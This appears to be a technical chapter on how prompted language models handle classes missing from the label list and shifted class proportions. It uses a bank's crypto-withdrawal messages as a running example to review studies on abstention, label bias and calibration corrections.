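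### Choosing examples for unfamiliar images

A retrieval system depends on a network that can tell which examples are similar, and in a specialised field an ordinary network may not be able to. Zhou and colleagues ran into this with medical images. They gave Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, one labelled image before each image it had to classify. A randomly chosen example made almost no difference to tumour detection and lowered accuracy on the other three datasets. The table compares two better ways of choosing with no example at all:

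| Example in the prompt | Tumours (2 classes) | Skin disease (7) | Lung disease (15) | Pneumonia (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 32.6% | 13.3% | 52.8% |
| Most similar, by a general image network | 59.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 51.7% |
| Most similar, by a network trained on these images | 62.8% | 40.9% | 13.4% | 54.2% |

The general network helped only with tumours. For the last row, the researchers trained the network on labelled images from other hospitals or sources so that it would place images of the same disease close together regardless of source.

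In another experiment, researchers tried 50 different examples with each of 77 tumour images, and for 73 of the images at least one example led to the right answer. This result overstates the benefit of examples because there were only two possible answers. Even if the examples had changed the model's answer at random, 50 attempts would almost always have included a correct one.

With up to seven examples, the method was roughly 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than an image classifier fine-tuned on the same data. The comparison favours prompting, because the researchers reported its accuracy at whichever number of examples worked best. It also doesn't show that a hospital can avoid training, since the network that chose the examples had been trained on the labelled images. If that network can already separate the classes, most of the retrieved examples will have the right label, and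 Gemini may be able to answer correctly just by copying it.

All the diseases in this experiment had labelled images, so they were not new classes either. The experiment changed where the images came from. Pretraining may not have included similar images, which makes the results relevant to a new disease. But a hospital facing a new disease would have few labelled images for training the network that chooses the examples.

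## What happens when the prompt leaves the new class out

In the experiments so far, the prompt included the new class. Suppose instead that nobody at the bank has noticed the crypto messages, so the prompt lists only "lost card" and "failed transfer". When a customer asks "When will my coins leave the exchange?", the model can pick one of the two listed labels, which would be wrong, or it can abstain or write a new label such as "crypto withdrawal". In tests of language models from 2023 to 2025, the models very often picked a listed label.

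### Deleting the correct label

In *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024), Hanzi Xu and colleagues deleted the correct label from the options in ordinary classification tasks. Their benchmark, KNOW-NO, has three tasks. MC-TEST consists of multiple-choice questions about stories for young schoolchildren, with four options each. BANK-77 is a sample of 1,000 queries from BANKING77, with its 77 classes as the options. In EQUINFER, the task is to pick which of four equations belongs in a gap in a research paper.

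After deleting the correct label, the researchers tried three prompts:

- Hint as an option: "none-of-them" appears among the options.
- Hint in the instruction: the prompt tells the model to answer "none-of-them" if no option is correct.
- No hint: the prompt simply asks for the correct option, as before.

With either hint, only the answer "none-of-them" counted as correct. Without a hint, the researchers read the answers themselves and also accepted a correct answer that the model had supplied. The table gives accuracy in percent:

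| Prompt | GPT-4o, MC-TEST | Claude 3 Opus, MC-TEST | Llama 3 8B, MC-TEST | People, MC-TEST | GPT-4o, BANK-77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label present | 98.67 | 98.26 | 94.23 | 100 | 69.40 |
| Deleted, hint as an option | 80.17 | 49.83 | 43.10 | 96 | 1.83 |
| Deleted, hint in the instruction | 80.40 | 62.17 | 3.83 | 97 | 6.17 |
| Deleted, no hint | 41.30 | 60.30 | 50.10 | 93 | 1.60 |
| Average with the label deleted | 67.29 | 57.43 | 32.34 | 95.33 | 3.20 |

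GPT-4o, which the paper calls GPT-4, fell from 98.67% to 67.29% on the children's stories and from 69.40% to about 3% on the bank queries. When "none-of-them" was one of 77 options for a bank query, GPT-4o chose it 1.83% of the time, compared with 1.3% for random guessing.

People did nearly as well when the prompt left out the correct label. The human test was small, with four people each answering 25 questions per prompt, and it covered only MC-TEST.

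Llama 3 8B scored much lower when the instruction mentioned "none-of-them" because of how answers were scored. The smaller open models often ignored the hint and wrote an answer of their own, which was marked wrong even when it was right. The 3.83% figure therefore understates how often Llama 3 rejected the listed options. A bank would be fairly happy with either "none-of-them" or an answer outside the list, since both keep the message away from the wrong team.

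The models also differed in how they presented a new answer. If the options were A, B and C, GPT-4o labelled its own answer "D". Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to reuse a letter from the list, as in "C. Rick" when option C was "Stephanie". Software that reads only the letter would record "Stephanie", and the bank would not find out that the model's answer was not on the list.

### When a remaining label is defensible

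One objection to the BANK-77 result is that many of the 77 classes overlap. For example, once the class for linking an existing card is removed, a bank employee might reasonably choose "lost or stolen card" for a customer who has found a lost card. GPT-4o also chose a different label for about 30% of the queries when the correct one was still available, so it had little reason to abstain on those after the correct label was removed. Without a human score on BANK-77, nobody can tell how many of the other answers were mistakes.

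Overlap is a less convincing explanation for MC-TEST, where people easily rejected the remaining options. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) also tried to rule out overlap in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, after screening out those where this would leave a defensible answer. One such question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but if that is removed, "an embryo" is close enough to be defensible.

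GPT-4o did most of the screening, and it agreed with human judgments on only 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions, so some ambiguous questions probably remained. Still, the effect was large, with average accuracy across 28 models falling from 73.8% to 35.0%. DeepSeek-V3, which did best, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 93.4% to 59.2%. The models could reason step by step before answering.

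Students struggle with such questions too. Tam and colleagues cite a classroom experiment in which average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was correct. The human score of 95% on children's stories is therefore a poor guide to how people would do on harder material.

The models' scores fell least in mathematics and most in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem first and then find that it isn't on the list. In business ethics it has to compare the options, and one will usually look better than the others. Sorting customer messages could resemble either case, depending on whether the model first works out what the customer wants or starts from the list.

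When "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer and the correct answer stayed, average accuracy also fell, by about six points from the ordinary test to 67.4%. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall in a similar check on part of MC-TEST. Results also varied with the wording of the extra option. GPT-4o mini correctly rejected all the options 37.6% of the time when the extra option read "Answer not found", and 49.4% of the time when it said that none of the options was correct.

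### Customer requests outside the list

Research on intent detection, the task of working out what a customer wants, is much closer to the bank's problem than exam questions are. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a list of supported intents and told it to answer "unknown" if a message matched none of them. They used the BANKING77 and CLINC150 datasets and left some of the classes off the list.

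The table shows the results on BANKING77, with a 2023 version of ChatGPT. UniNL is a smaller classifier that the researchers trained on labelled messages from the listed classes, and it rejects messages that lie far from its training examples. The figures are the percentages of messages that each system handled correctly:

| Classes on the list | ChatGPT, listed classes | ChatGPT, unlisted classes | UniNL, listed classes | UniNL, unlisted classes |
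|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.2 | 39.1 | 78.6 | 93.0 |
| 50% | 71.3 | 22.2 | 84.7 | 78.2 |
| 75% | 62.9 | 15.6 | 81.8 | 85.7 |

ChatGPT was somewhat behind UniNL on the listed classes and very far behind on the unlisted ones, and it got worse as the list grew. A longer list is more likely to contain a class that resembles the message. However, the comparison favoured UniNL, which had labelled messages to learn from, while ChatGPT had only the class names.

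Wang and colleagues therefore added examples to the prompt. They listed between 5 and 40 classes, with up to five examples of each, and tested with messages from those classes and from 20 unlisted ones. The percentage of unlisted messages that each system detected was:

| Listed classes | No examples | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class | UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
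| 20 | 48.5 | 62.4 | 65.8 | 87.9 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 77.3 |

With five listed classes, ChatGPT almost matched the trained classifier. With 40, giving it five examples per class instead of one raised its accuracy on the listed classes from 76.5% to 86.8%, but lowered its detection of messages from unlisted classes from 45.6% to 32.8%. This may be because the model copies labels from similar examples, and more examples give it more to copy from. A bank that measured only accuracy on its known classes would think the extra examples had helped.

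A stronger model didn't fix the problem in this study. With 20 listed classes and no examples, GPT-4 handled 87.5% of messages from listed classes correctly, compared with 74.8% for ChatGPT. For messages from unlisted classes, GPT-4 scored 49.5% and ChatGPT 48.5%. Both models date from 2023, and one comparison is weak evidence for a trend.

*Beyond Retraining* (2025) found a similar result for images. With 25 listed classes, GPT-4o did about as well as a specialised method, but it fell far behind with 65 and with 100. The three tests used different datasets, so the number of classes may not be the only reason.

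Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were understandable. When asked "Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled?", which belonged to an unlisted class, it chose a label about charges for topping up. Other answers were hardly mistakes. When a user asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100, ChatGPT answered "math", which is more useful than "unknown" to someone trying to find out about new classes. The researchers counted this as a failure because "math" was neither on the list nor "unknown". In one CLINC150 experiment, about 8.5% of the answers were new labels like this.

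### Newer models and different questions

*Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion weights, the newest from 2025, on BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64. Each prompt contained the five labelled examples most similar to the new message, and the models explained their reasoning before answering.

The researchers compared two ways of asking, which they call implicit and explicit. In the implicit version, they asked the model which class the message belongs to and told it to answer "unknown" if unsure. In the explicit version, they used a separate prompt to ask whether the message is an outlier with a different intent from the examples. The explicit question caught more messages from unlisted classes, while the implicit one wrongly flagged fewer messages from listed classes. A bank that mostly worries about crypto messages being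 put in the wrong class would prefer the explicit question, and one with few staff to read rejected messages might prefer the implicit one.

They also compared the models with three classifiers trained on a few examples per class, using the implicit prompt and a majority vote within each group:

| Result | Listed classes | Unlisted classes |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups correct | 84.6% | 19.4% |
| Only the language models correct | 8.3% | 22.6% |
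| Only the trained classifiers correct | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Both groups wrong | 5.4% | 39.4% |

Adding the rows shows that the language models were right on 93% of messages from listed classes and 42% of those from unlisted ones, compared with 86% and 38% for the trained classifiers. The language models had a small lead on both, unlike ChatGPT in the earlier study, but these trained classifiers had far fewer labelled messages to learn from than UniNL did.

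### Class names without meaning

A model might reject a message because it can think of a better name for it than the classes it was given. If the classes are "Person" and "Animal" and the word to classify is "Paris", the model can easily think of "Location". In *Few-Shot Open-Set Classification via Reasoning-Aware Decomposition*, Singh and Yannakoudakis (2025) replaced the class names with letters to remove this clue. The model then had to work out from the examples what "Class A" meant, and answer "None of these" if nothing fitted.

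The first test compared four models with 2 to 13 billion weights on naming types of entity. All four did well when the labels were ordinary names, even on classes the prompt didn't list, and much worse when the labels were letters. The scoring was generous because it counted any label from outside the prompt as a rejection, even a letter the model had made up.

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. On CLINC150, with ten broad topics as the listed classes, the F1 score for messages outside those topics was between 0.19 and 0.25 when the model reasoned step by step, and 0.00 after fine-tuning on the examples. In fine-tuning, the correct answer was always one of the listed letters, so the model got no training in when to answer "None of these".

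The score for step-by-step reasoning may be even worse than it looks. The test had 500 messages from the listed topics and 100 from outside them. If the researchers calculated F1 over all 600, a program that rejected every message would have scored about 0.29.

Reasoning also depended on a hint in the prompt that some inputs might not fit. Without it, the CLINC150 score with eight examples per class fell from 0.21 to 0.00. More examples could lower scores here too. With fear, love and gratitude as the listed emotions, the F1 score for other emotions was 0.59 with four examples of each, 0.40 with eight and 0.10 with sixteen.

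Singh and Yannakoudakis train a second version of the model to score how well several pieces of reasoning support each label. They reject the input if no label stands out. This improved rejection in most of their tests, but on CLINC150 it reached only 0.26 to 0.30, about what rejecting everything might score.

A larger model helped much more on some tasks than on others. Using reasoning, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, reached an F1 score of 0.93 on one set of entity types, where the small model scored 0.36. On CLINC150, the larger model scored 0.45.

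None of the studies described so far in this section tested a model released in 2026. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 and may abstain much more reliably, but these results don't show whether they do. The bank can get some idea by using the KNOW-NO method. For example, it can remove "failed transfer" from the prompt, run a few hundred labelled failed-transfer messages through the model, and count how many the model still assigns to one of the listed classes. Repeating this for each class gives a range of error rates. The error rate for a real new class could fall outside that range if the class is unusually close to a known one.

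### Why examples of "unknown" may not cover the next class

One option is to treat "unknown" as another class and include examples of it in the prompt. The bank might add three mortgage questions, all labelled "unknown".

Messages from an ordinary class have something in common, but unknown messages share only the fact that they fit no known class. The mortgage examples show the model that mortgage questions are unknown. A message about a crypto withdrawal that hasn't arrived looks more like a failed transfer than a mortgage question. If the model copies the label of the most similar example, it will answer "failed transfer", as it would have without the mortgage examples. Adding crypto examples would help with crypto messages but not with the next new topic.

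Examples can still help indirectly, by showing that "unknown" is an acceptable answer, and perhaps how different a message has to be to deserve it. Grote and colleagues tested this by adding five examples of "unknown" to their prompts. These had to come from classes other than the ones the models would have to reject, because all the messages from those classes were in the test set. The examples made only a small difference on average with the implicit question. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they helped with the explicit question.

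Wang and colleagues also considered adding such examples. They point out that developers would have to estimate the number of unknown intents and collect examples that cover them well enough, both of which are difficult.

*SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an air traffic control system that does put "unknown" examples in the prompt. The system checks whether pilots have correctly repeated each instruction back to the controller. It combines a language model, which was not retrained, with a small trained classifier. The classifier draws a separate boundary around each known kind of exchange and compares new exchanges with their nearest neighbours to find those that fit no known kind. The prompt then contains similar past exchanges for every class, including "unknown".

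Deng and colleagues report 91.05% accuracy at open-set detection. They describe the unknown class as absent from training, but they take the prompt's examples of every class, including "unknown", from the training set. If those examples resemble the unknown exchanges in the test, the system is recognising a kind of exchange it has already been shown. The data were also partly synthetic, and real exchanges between controllers and pilots may be unusual in ways that the synthetic ones are not.

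### Using disagreement to route messages

The bank could also run both a language model and a trained classifier on each message and send the message to a person when the two disagree, as Grote and colleagues suggest. They found that the two kinds of system often failed on different messages from unlisted classes.

If a person read every message that the language models reject and every message on which the two groups disagree, they would see at least 61% of the messages from unlisted classes, compared with 42% if the bank relied on the language models alone. They would also have to read at least 10% of the messages from listed classes. Both groups mistook the other 39% of unlisted messages for messages from listed classes, and the bank would miss any to which both gave the same label. This is only a rough calculation from the results of Grote and colleagues, who did not build and test such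 a system.

### Training a model to abstain

If prompting isn't enough, developers can fine-tune the model on cases where no option is correct. Tam and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B. They made three versions of each MMLU training question: the original, one where "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, and one where it replaced a wrong answer. They then trained one copy of the model on correct responses and another on pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

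| Test questions | Before | Trained on correct responses | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" is correct | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

Training on pairs doubled accuracy when "None of the above" was correct, but lowered it by more than nine points when it wasn't. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the original model rarely chose "None of the above" and so was mostly choosing among three options instead of four. On GPQA, a harder science benchmark, the training also raised accuracy on questions with no correct option from 18.2% to 38.9%.

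In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed no examples of unknown classes. Their task was to identify a radio signal's modulation, the way it carries information. They chose it partly because raw radio waveforms do not appear in the text that language models learn from, so a held-out type of signal is unfamiliar to the model.

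In each round of training, the model received every signal twice, each time with a different half of the known classes in the prompt. It had to name the correct class when that class was listed and answer "UNKNOWN" when it was not. At the bank, a lost-card message would appear once with "lost card" on the list and once with only "failed transfer".

The researchers point out that a model could get every training prompt right without learning to reject new classes. It could learn to find the closest known class and answer "UNKNOWN" only if that class isn't on the list. Once deployed, the model would always see the full list of known classes, so it would never abstain. It would label a crypto message "failed transfer", for example, because that is the closest known class and it is on the list.

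Zhang and colleagues report that pretraining on language is what allowed the training to carry over to unseen signals. They also adjusted the decision rule. For each signal, they calculated the margin between the best class and "UNKNOWN":

```
margin = log p(best class) − log p(UNKNOWN)
standardised margin = (margin − average margin for that class)
                      ÷ standard deviation for that class
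```

The averages come from held-back signals of known types, grouped by the class the model chose. Suppose lost-card messages usually have a margin of about 6 and failed transfers a margin of about 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A margin of 3.5 is normal for a failed transfer (a standardised margin of 0.5) but suspiciously low for a lost card (−2.5). A single threshold on the raw margin would treat the two alike. The researchers set the threshold on the standardised margin so that about 5% of the known signals fell below it.

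The method, which is based on a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, was tested four times, with two, three, four or five of eleven modulation types held out. It averaged 83.4 on a 100-point measure that combines correct classification with rejection across all thresholds, compared with 76.7 for the next best method. Its lowest score was 73.5, while every other method scored 66 or below in at least one test.

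The results are less impressive at a practical threshold. When set to accept 95% of known signals, the method also accepted 42% of unseen ones as known in the best of the four tests and 90% in the worst. In that worst test, which held out five types, a specialised radio network accepted only 31%. The method was still the most consistent of those compared.

### Naming the new class

When a model abstains, the bank learns only that a message fits none of the classes in the prompt. To set up a crypto team, the bank also needs to know what the rejected messages have in common. Language models can suggest names for new classes, as ChatGPT did with "math", but if they label one message at a time, they may give the same class several names. One crypto message might be labelled "crypto withdrawal", the next "bitcoin transfer" and a third "wallet issue", and somebody then has to work out that these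 are the same class.

*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for finding and naming new topics. It contains about 960,000 texts, mostly news, in 12 languages. Each language starts with four known topics, and more appear in each of three test stages. Systems can use the whole unlabelled test set, as in open-set label shift.

The researchers also propose a method of their own, based on BERT classifiers:

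1. Flag the 15% of test texts that look least like the known topics.
2. Sort the flagged texts into between two and eight clusters.
3. Pick ten keywords for each cluster, favouring words that are common in that cluster and absent from the others.
4. Retrain the classifier with the clusters as new classes, using the 40% of texts in each cluster that are closest to its keywords.

The keywords serve as the name. To score the results, a program matches each set of keywords with the true topic name closest in meaning. Accuracy on the new topics was:

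| Language | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 84.5% | 52.3% | 25.4% |
| French | 85.9% | 47.6% | 29.3% |
| English | 45.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| Turkish | 10.2% | 4.3% | 2.5% |

The method worked well on the first new topics in Arabic and French, then got steadily worse, perhaps partly because a classifier that retrains on its own guesses also learns from its mistakes. The fixed 15% is another weakness, because the method does not estimate how common the new topics are. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier implies that they made up about 65% of the French texts in the first stage. Retraining evidently recovered many of the texts that the first step had missed, but there is no reason to expect that every time.

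Costache and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task in French and Turkish, for the first stage only because of the cost. One prompt asked it to read the texts and list all the topics, old and new, and a second asked it to assign each text to a topic. Overall accuracy, including the known topics, was:

| Language | Fixed-list classifier | BERT-based method | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 34.0% | 88.9% | 71.3% |
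| Turkish | 51.8% | 50.7% | 45.4% |

In French, GPT-4o identified much of the new-topic text that the fixed-list classifier could not, but in Turkish neither method beat a classifier that could not predict a new topic.

For Turkish, GPT-4o immediately proposed almost all the topic labels from the original dataset, including some that presumably had no texts in the first stage. The researchers suspect that it remembered the labels from pretraining. For French, whose texts the researchers had collected themselves, it proposed many separate topics. Too many topics would also be a nuisance for the bank, which would have to merge them before deciding how many teams it needs.

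In *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) study networks of linked items with text attached. They first have a language model suggest possible names for classes missing from the list. The model's initial judgments also help train a separate classifier to find items from new classes. The language model then chooses a name for each item the classifier finds, this time with the suggested names in the prompt. Ma and colleagues report up to 70% accuracy at assigning items to the right new class.

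Suggesting names for the new class helps only if the list is short. On the Citeseer dataset, the suggested names ranged so widely that including them made the prompt little more specific than a general one. Ma and colleagues add that the method depends on the language model's knowledge of the existing classes' subject. It should therefore work better when the new class is about crypto withdrawals than when it is about a fault code used only inside one bank.

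## Class proportions and the preferences models bring from training

Open-set label shift adds a class and changes the class proportions. A language model whose prompt names "crypto withdrawal" can assign that label, but it may assign it to 5% or 50% of messages when 30% are about crypto withdrawals.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two sources of such errors. One is the mix of labels among the prompt examples. Models tend to favour the most common label, which is called majority-label bias, and the labels nearest the end of the prompt. The other is prior preference, such as favouring words that were common in pretraining. *Beyond Performance* (2024) calls the combined effect label bias, meaning that a model gives some answers a higher probability whatever the input.

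*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the length of a label can matter too. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a label of four tokens at 0.8 each scores 0.41, while a label of one token at 0.8 scores 0.8. A long name for the new class could therefore make the model less likely to choose it.

Models can have opposite preferences on the same data. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compares the answers "yes", "no" and "not applicable" from several models on 20,000 items about accounting standards. Of the items labeled "not applicable" by majority vote, GPT-4.1 answered "no" to 47% and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.5%. Of the items labeled "no", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "not applicable" to 25% and GPT-4.1 to 0.2%. The votes came from language models, so these figures measure disagreement and don't show which model was right.

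### Majority-label bias

Zhao and colleagues described majority-label bias in GPT-3 in 2021, and researchers have since found it in stronger models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, CVPR 2025) gave GPT-4 and Gemini eight labelled medical images before each image to classify. They kept the test data fixed and changed the ratio of the two classes among the examples from 4:4 to 6:2 or 7:1, with each class in turn as the majority.

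Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons, by up to 13 percentage points. GPT-4 scored only 54% on one dataset even with a balanced prompt, so its drops there mean little. Accuracy rose only for GPT-4 on chest X-rays, from 91.7% to 95.8% at 6:2 and 95.0% at 7:1. The uneven prompt may have offset a prior preference for the other class, but the experiment doesn't test this.

*BiasICL* (2025) reports that commercial models, when given medical images, chose a diagnosis more often as it appeared more often in the prompt's examples, and that the relationship was nearly linear.

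The effect can also be very lopsided. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They kept the 200 answers from each dataset fixed and changed only the four examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that the model accepted:

| Examples in the prompt | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
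|---|---|---|
| 1 "yes", 3 "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 "yes", 1 "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Extra "yes" examples raised acceptance to 20 to 30 points above the human figure, but extra "no" examples had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards "yes", so the "no" examples only cancelled that leaning. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because acceptance with balanced examples was already close to the human figure. The increase also comes from a single set of four examples, which had a different mix of question types from the others. Tests with one example in the prompt showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

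If the bank's prompt contains three failed transfers and one crypto withdrawal, the imbalance could therefore matter a lot or hardly at all. Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem, because if 5% of messages are about crypto, a model that never gives the crypto label can still be 95% accurate. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class. In a two-class task, that model would score at most 50%.

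The obvious remedy is to balance the examples. Szczęsny's proposed method (2025) does this and alternates between the most and least common classes to try to find more inputs from rare classes. A stronger model may also help. In a test on film reviews with four examples, the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a smaller majority effect in larger and instruction-tuned models. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026.

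### Good ranking, wrong shares

Even with balanced examples, a model's prior preference for some classes can distort the proportions of classes it predicts. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) argues that this is the main problem with a prompted model. It claims that the model's p(x | y) is close to the true one but its p(y) is not, so the mismatch between model and data is a label shift.

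The evidence comes from AUROC because nobody can observe the true p(x | y) directly. If a model gets only the class proportions wrong, its odds for one class are too high by the same factor on every input. This doesn't change how it ranks the inputs, so its AUROC is unaffected, but many of its decisions are wrong.

GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, showed this pattern on SST-2 film reviews with four examples in the prompt. Averaged over runs, its AUROC was typically above 95%, but its F1 score barely reached 80%. Its predicted share of positive reviews was above one half unless all four examples were negative, so even three negative examples did not outweigh its prior preference for the positive label.

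One prompt contained four positive examples and no negative ones, which resembles the bank's position before it has any crypto examples. With this prompt, the model labelled almost everything positive. Correcting the shares largely fixed this, but the experiment considered only the two permitted labels, and both classes were familiar from pretraining.

The paper acknowledges that a high AUROC doesn't prove that p(x | y) is right. It argues that a good ranking is enough, since the correction only has to move the decision threshold. But the formula also needs calibrated probabilities, as it does with trained classifiers, and even newer models may not be well calibrated. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) found that language models were comparable to Jev in accuracy and AUROC but generally worse calibrated. Wrong class shares or general overconfidence could cause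 the worse calibration.

### The correction

The correction has the same form as the one for trained classifiers, with the model's own shares in place of the training shares:

```
corrected score = model's score × (true share ÷ model's own share), rescaled to sum to one
```

The 2023 method finds the model's own class shares by having it continue the prompt to write 100 new inputs. The method then averages the label probabilities the model gives them.

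Suppose the bank considers only crypto withdrawals and failed transfers. The model's own shares are 5% crypto and 95% failed transfer, and the true shares are 30% and 70%. One message gets a score of 0.2 for crypto:

| Class | Model's score | True share ÷ model's share | Product | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto withdrawal | 0.2 | 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6 | 1.20 | 1.20 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 0.67 |
| Failed transfer | 0.8 | 0.7 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.59 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 0.33 |

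The message now goes to the crypto team, as does any message with an original score above about 0.11. Temperature scaling could not achieve this, because with two classes it never moves a score across 0.5. *IFRS Compliance Verification* also states that temperature scaling cannot correct a shift in the class shares.

The correction depends heavily on the model's own share when that share is small. If the bank estimated that share at 10% instead of 5%, the corrected score would be 0.49 and the message would stay with the transfers team.

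The 2023 experiments covered 12 classification tasks and 12 models with 0.8 to 33 billion parameters, using two, four or eight examples in the prompt. The correction raised F1, averaged over the classes, by up to 27 percentage points. With four examples, GPT2-XL scored 0.64 with the correction, while the 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 0.57 without it. The correction also made results less sensitive to the choice of examples. On AG News, the standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 0.25 to 0.03. The gains were larger for small models, so they are a poor guide to how much the correction would help a current model.

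### Where the true shares come from

In practice, the bank would not know the true shares given in this example. The 2023 experiments, like earlier work, assumed that all classes were equally common. Under that assumption, the crypto score would be 0.83 instead of 0.67. If crypto messages made up only 10% of the total, the correct score would be about 0.35, and a bank that assumed equal shares would send the message to the wrong team. The paper names this assumption as its main limitation.

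In *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) used real unlabelled texts instead of generated ones. The full version of their method adjusts the scores until the average corrected probability of each class equals its assumed share. A few dozen texts were enough in their tests with GPT-2 XL. But the texts are used only to measure how far the model's answers are from the assumed shares, which must come from knowledge of the task or from assuming that they are equal. On an unbalanced task, assuming equal shares would push even an accurate model's probabilities away from the true shares.

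A new class has no past data, so the simplest way to estimate its share is to label a random sample of recent messages. If staff label 200 and find 60 about crypto, the estimated share is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Across that range, the corrected score in the example stays between 0.60 and 0.73, so the decision doesn't change.

*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) labels a whole batch at once, choosing the most probable assignment that gives each class its specified share. This doesn't require knowing the model's own shares. Suppose one input scores 0.4 and 0.6 for two classes and another scores 0.1 and 0.9. Ordinary classification puts both in the second class. If each class must get one input, the first input moves to the first class.

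When the true shares were supplied, this raised accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points across 17 image datasets and about 15 points across four text datasets. On Amazon reviews, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 91.7%. The models were CLIP for images and BERT for text, both much older than today's language models.

### Rare categories and prior lock-in

A longer prompt does not necessarily correct the class proportions. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, asked two models with 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, to write records resembling those in each of three tables, which covered card transactions, a census and bank marketing. The prompt described the columns and included between 0 and 100 real records, and the models generated 10,000 new records for each set-up.

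The prompt stated the fraud rate in the real transactions, 0.58%, so about 58 of every 10,000 generated records should have been fraudulent. Neither model generated a fraudulent record in any run, regardless of the number of examples. Qwen2.5 produced about 9 per 10,000 after fine-tuning on 10% of the table and about 15 after fine-tuning on half of it.

For other columns, the researchers measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares and the model's. If the true shares are 20%, 50% and 30% and the model produces 25%, 65% and 10%, the distance is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.20. With 100 examples, the distance was at most 0.16 for columns with nine or fewer categories and at least 0.21 for those with 12 or more. For a column of 494 occupations, it was 0.83 for Qwen2.5 and 0.90 for Mistral.

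A small sample can't show the exact shares of many categories, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. For five of the columns, Pelusi and colleagues calculated that copying the frequencies in 100 random records would give an average distance of 0.12 to 0.14. The models' distances were 0.21 to 0.58. They attribute the difference to frequencies from pretraining that the examples don't override, and call this "categorical prior lock-in".

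These results also call for caution because the prompt gave statistics for the numerical columns but no category frequencies, except for the label. It also did not list the values of the columns with the most categories. The fraud result has a further weakness, because each run used one fixed set of examples, and a random sample of 100 transactions has a 56% chance of containing no fraud.

These models were also generating records rather than classifying them, and a model that never generates a fraudulent transaction may still classify one correctly. The result matters more directly for calibration methods that generate their own inputs. If the model hardly ever generates anything resembling the new class, its own share for that class will be close to zero, where small errors in the share change the corrected score most.

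### Estimating shares from a language model's answers

In principle, the statistical estimators of class shares can use a language model's answers. With a fixed prompt, the model is a classifier, and its error rates carry over under label shift as any other classifier's do. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) states the error-rate method for an arbitrary classifier, and the incremental estimator from Zhang and colleagues accepts any classifier that gives probabilities.

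Suppose the model gives the crypto label to 60% of crypto messages and 2% of all others, and to 19.4% of this month's messages. The true share is then

```
(0.194 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.30
```

Researchers already use this formula with language models. *AuAu* (2026) applies it to a model that checks other models' answers for authoritarian content. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate the fraction of correct answers, and adds confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the error rates.

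100 labelled messages of each kind would give the bank a margin of error of about 6 points under their variance formula, even with unlimited unlabelled messages. Labelling 200 random messages and counting each kind does almost as well. The advantage of estimating error rates comes in later months, when the bank can reuse them without labelling anything new.

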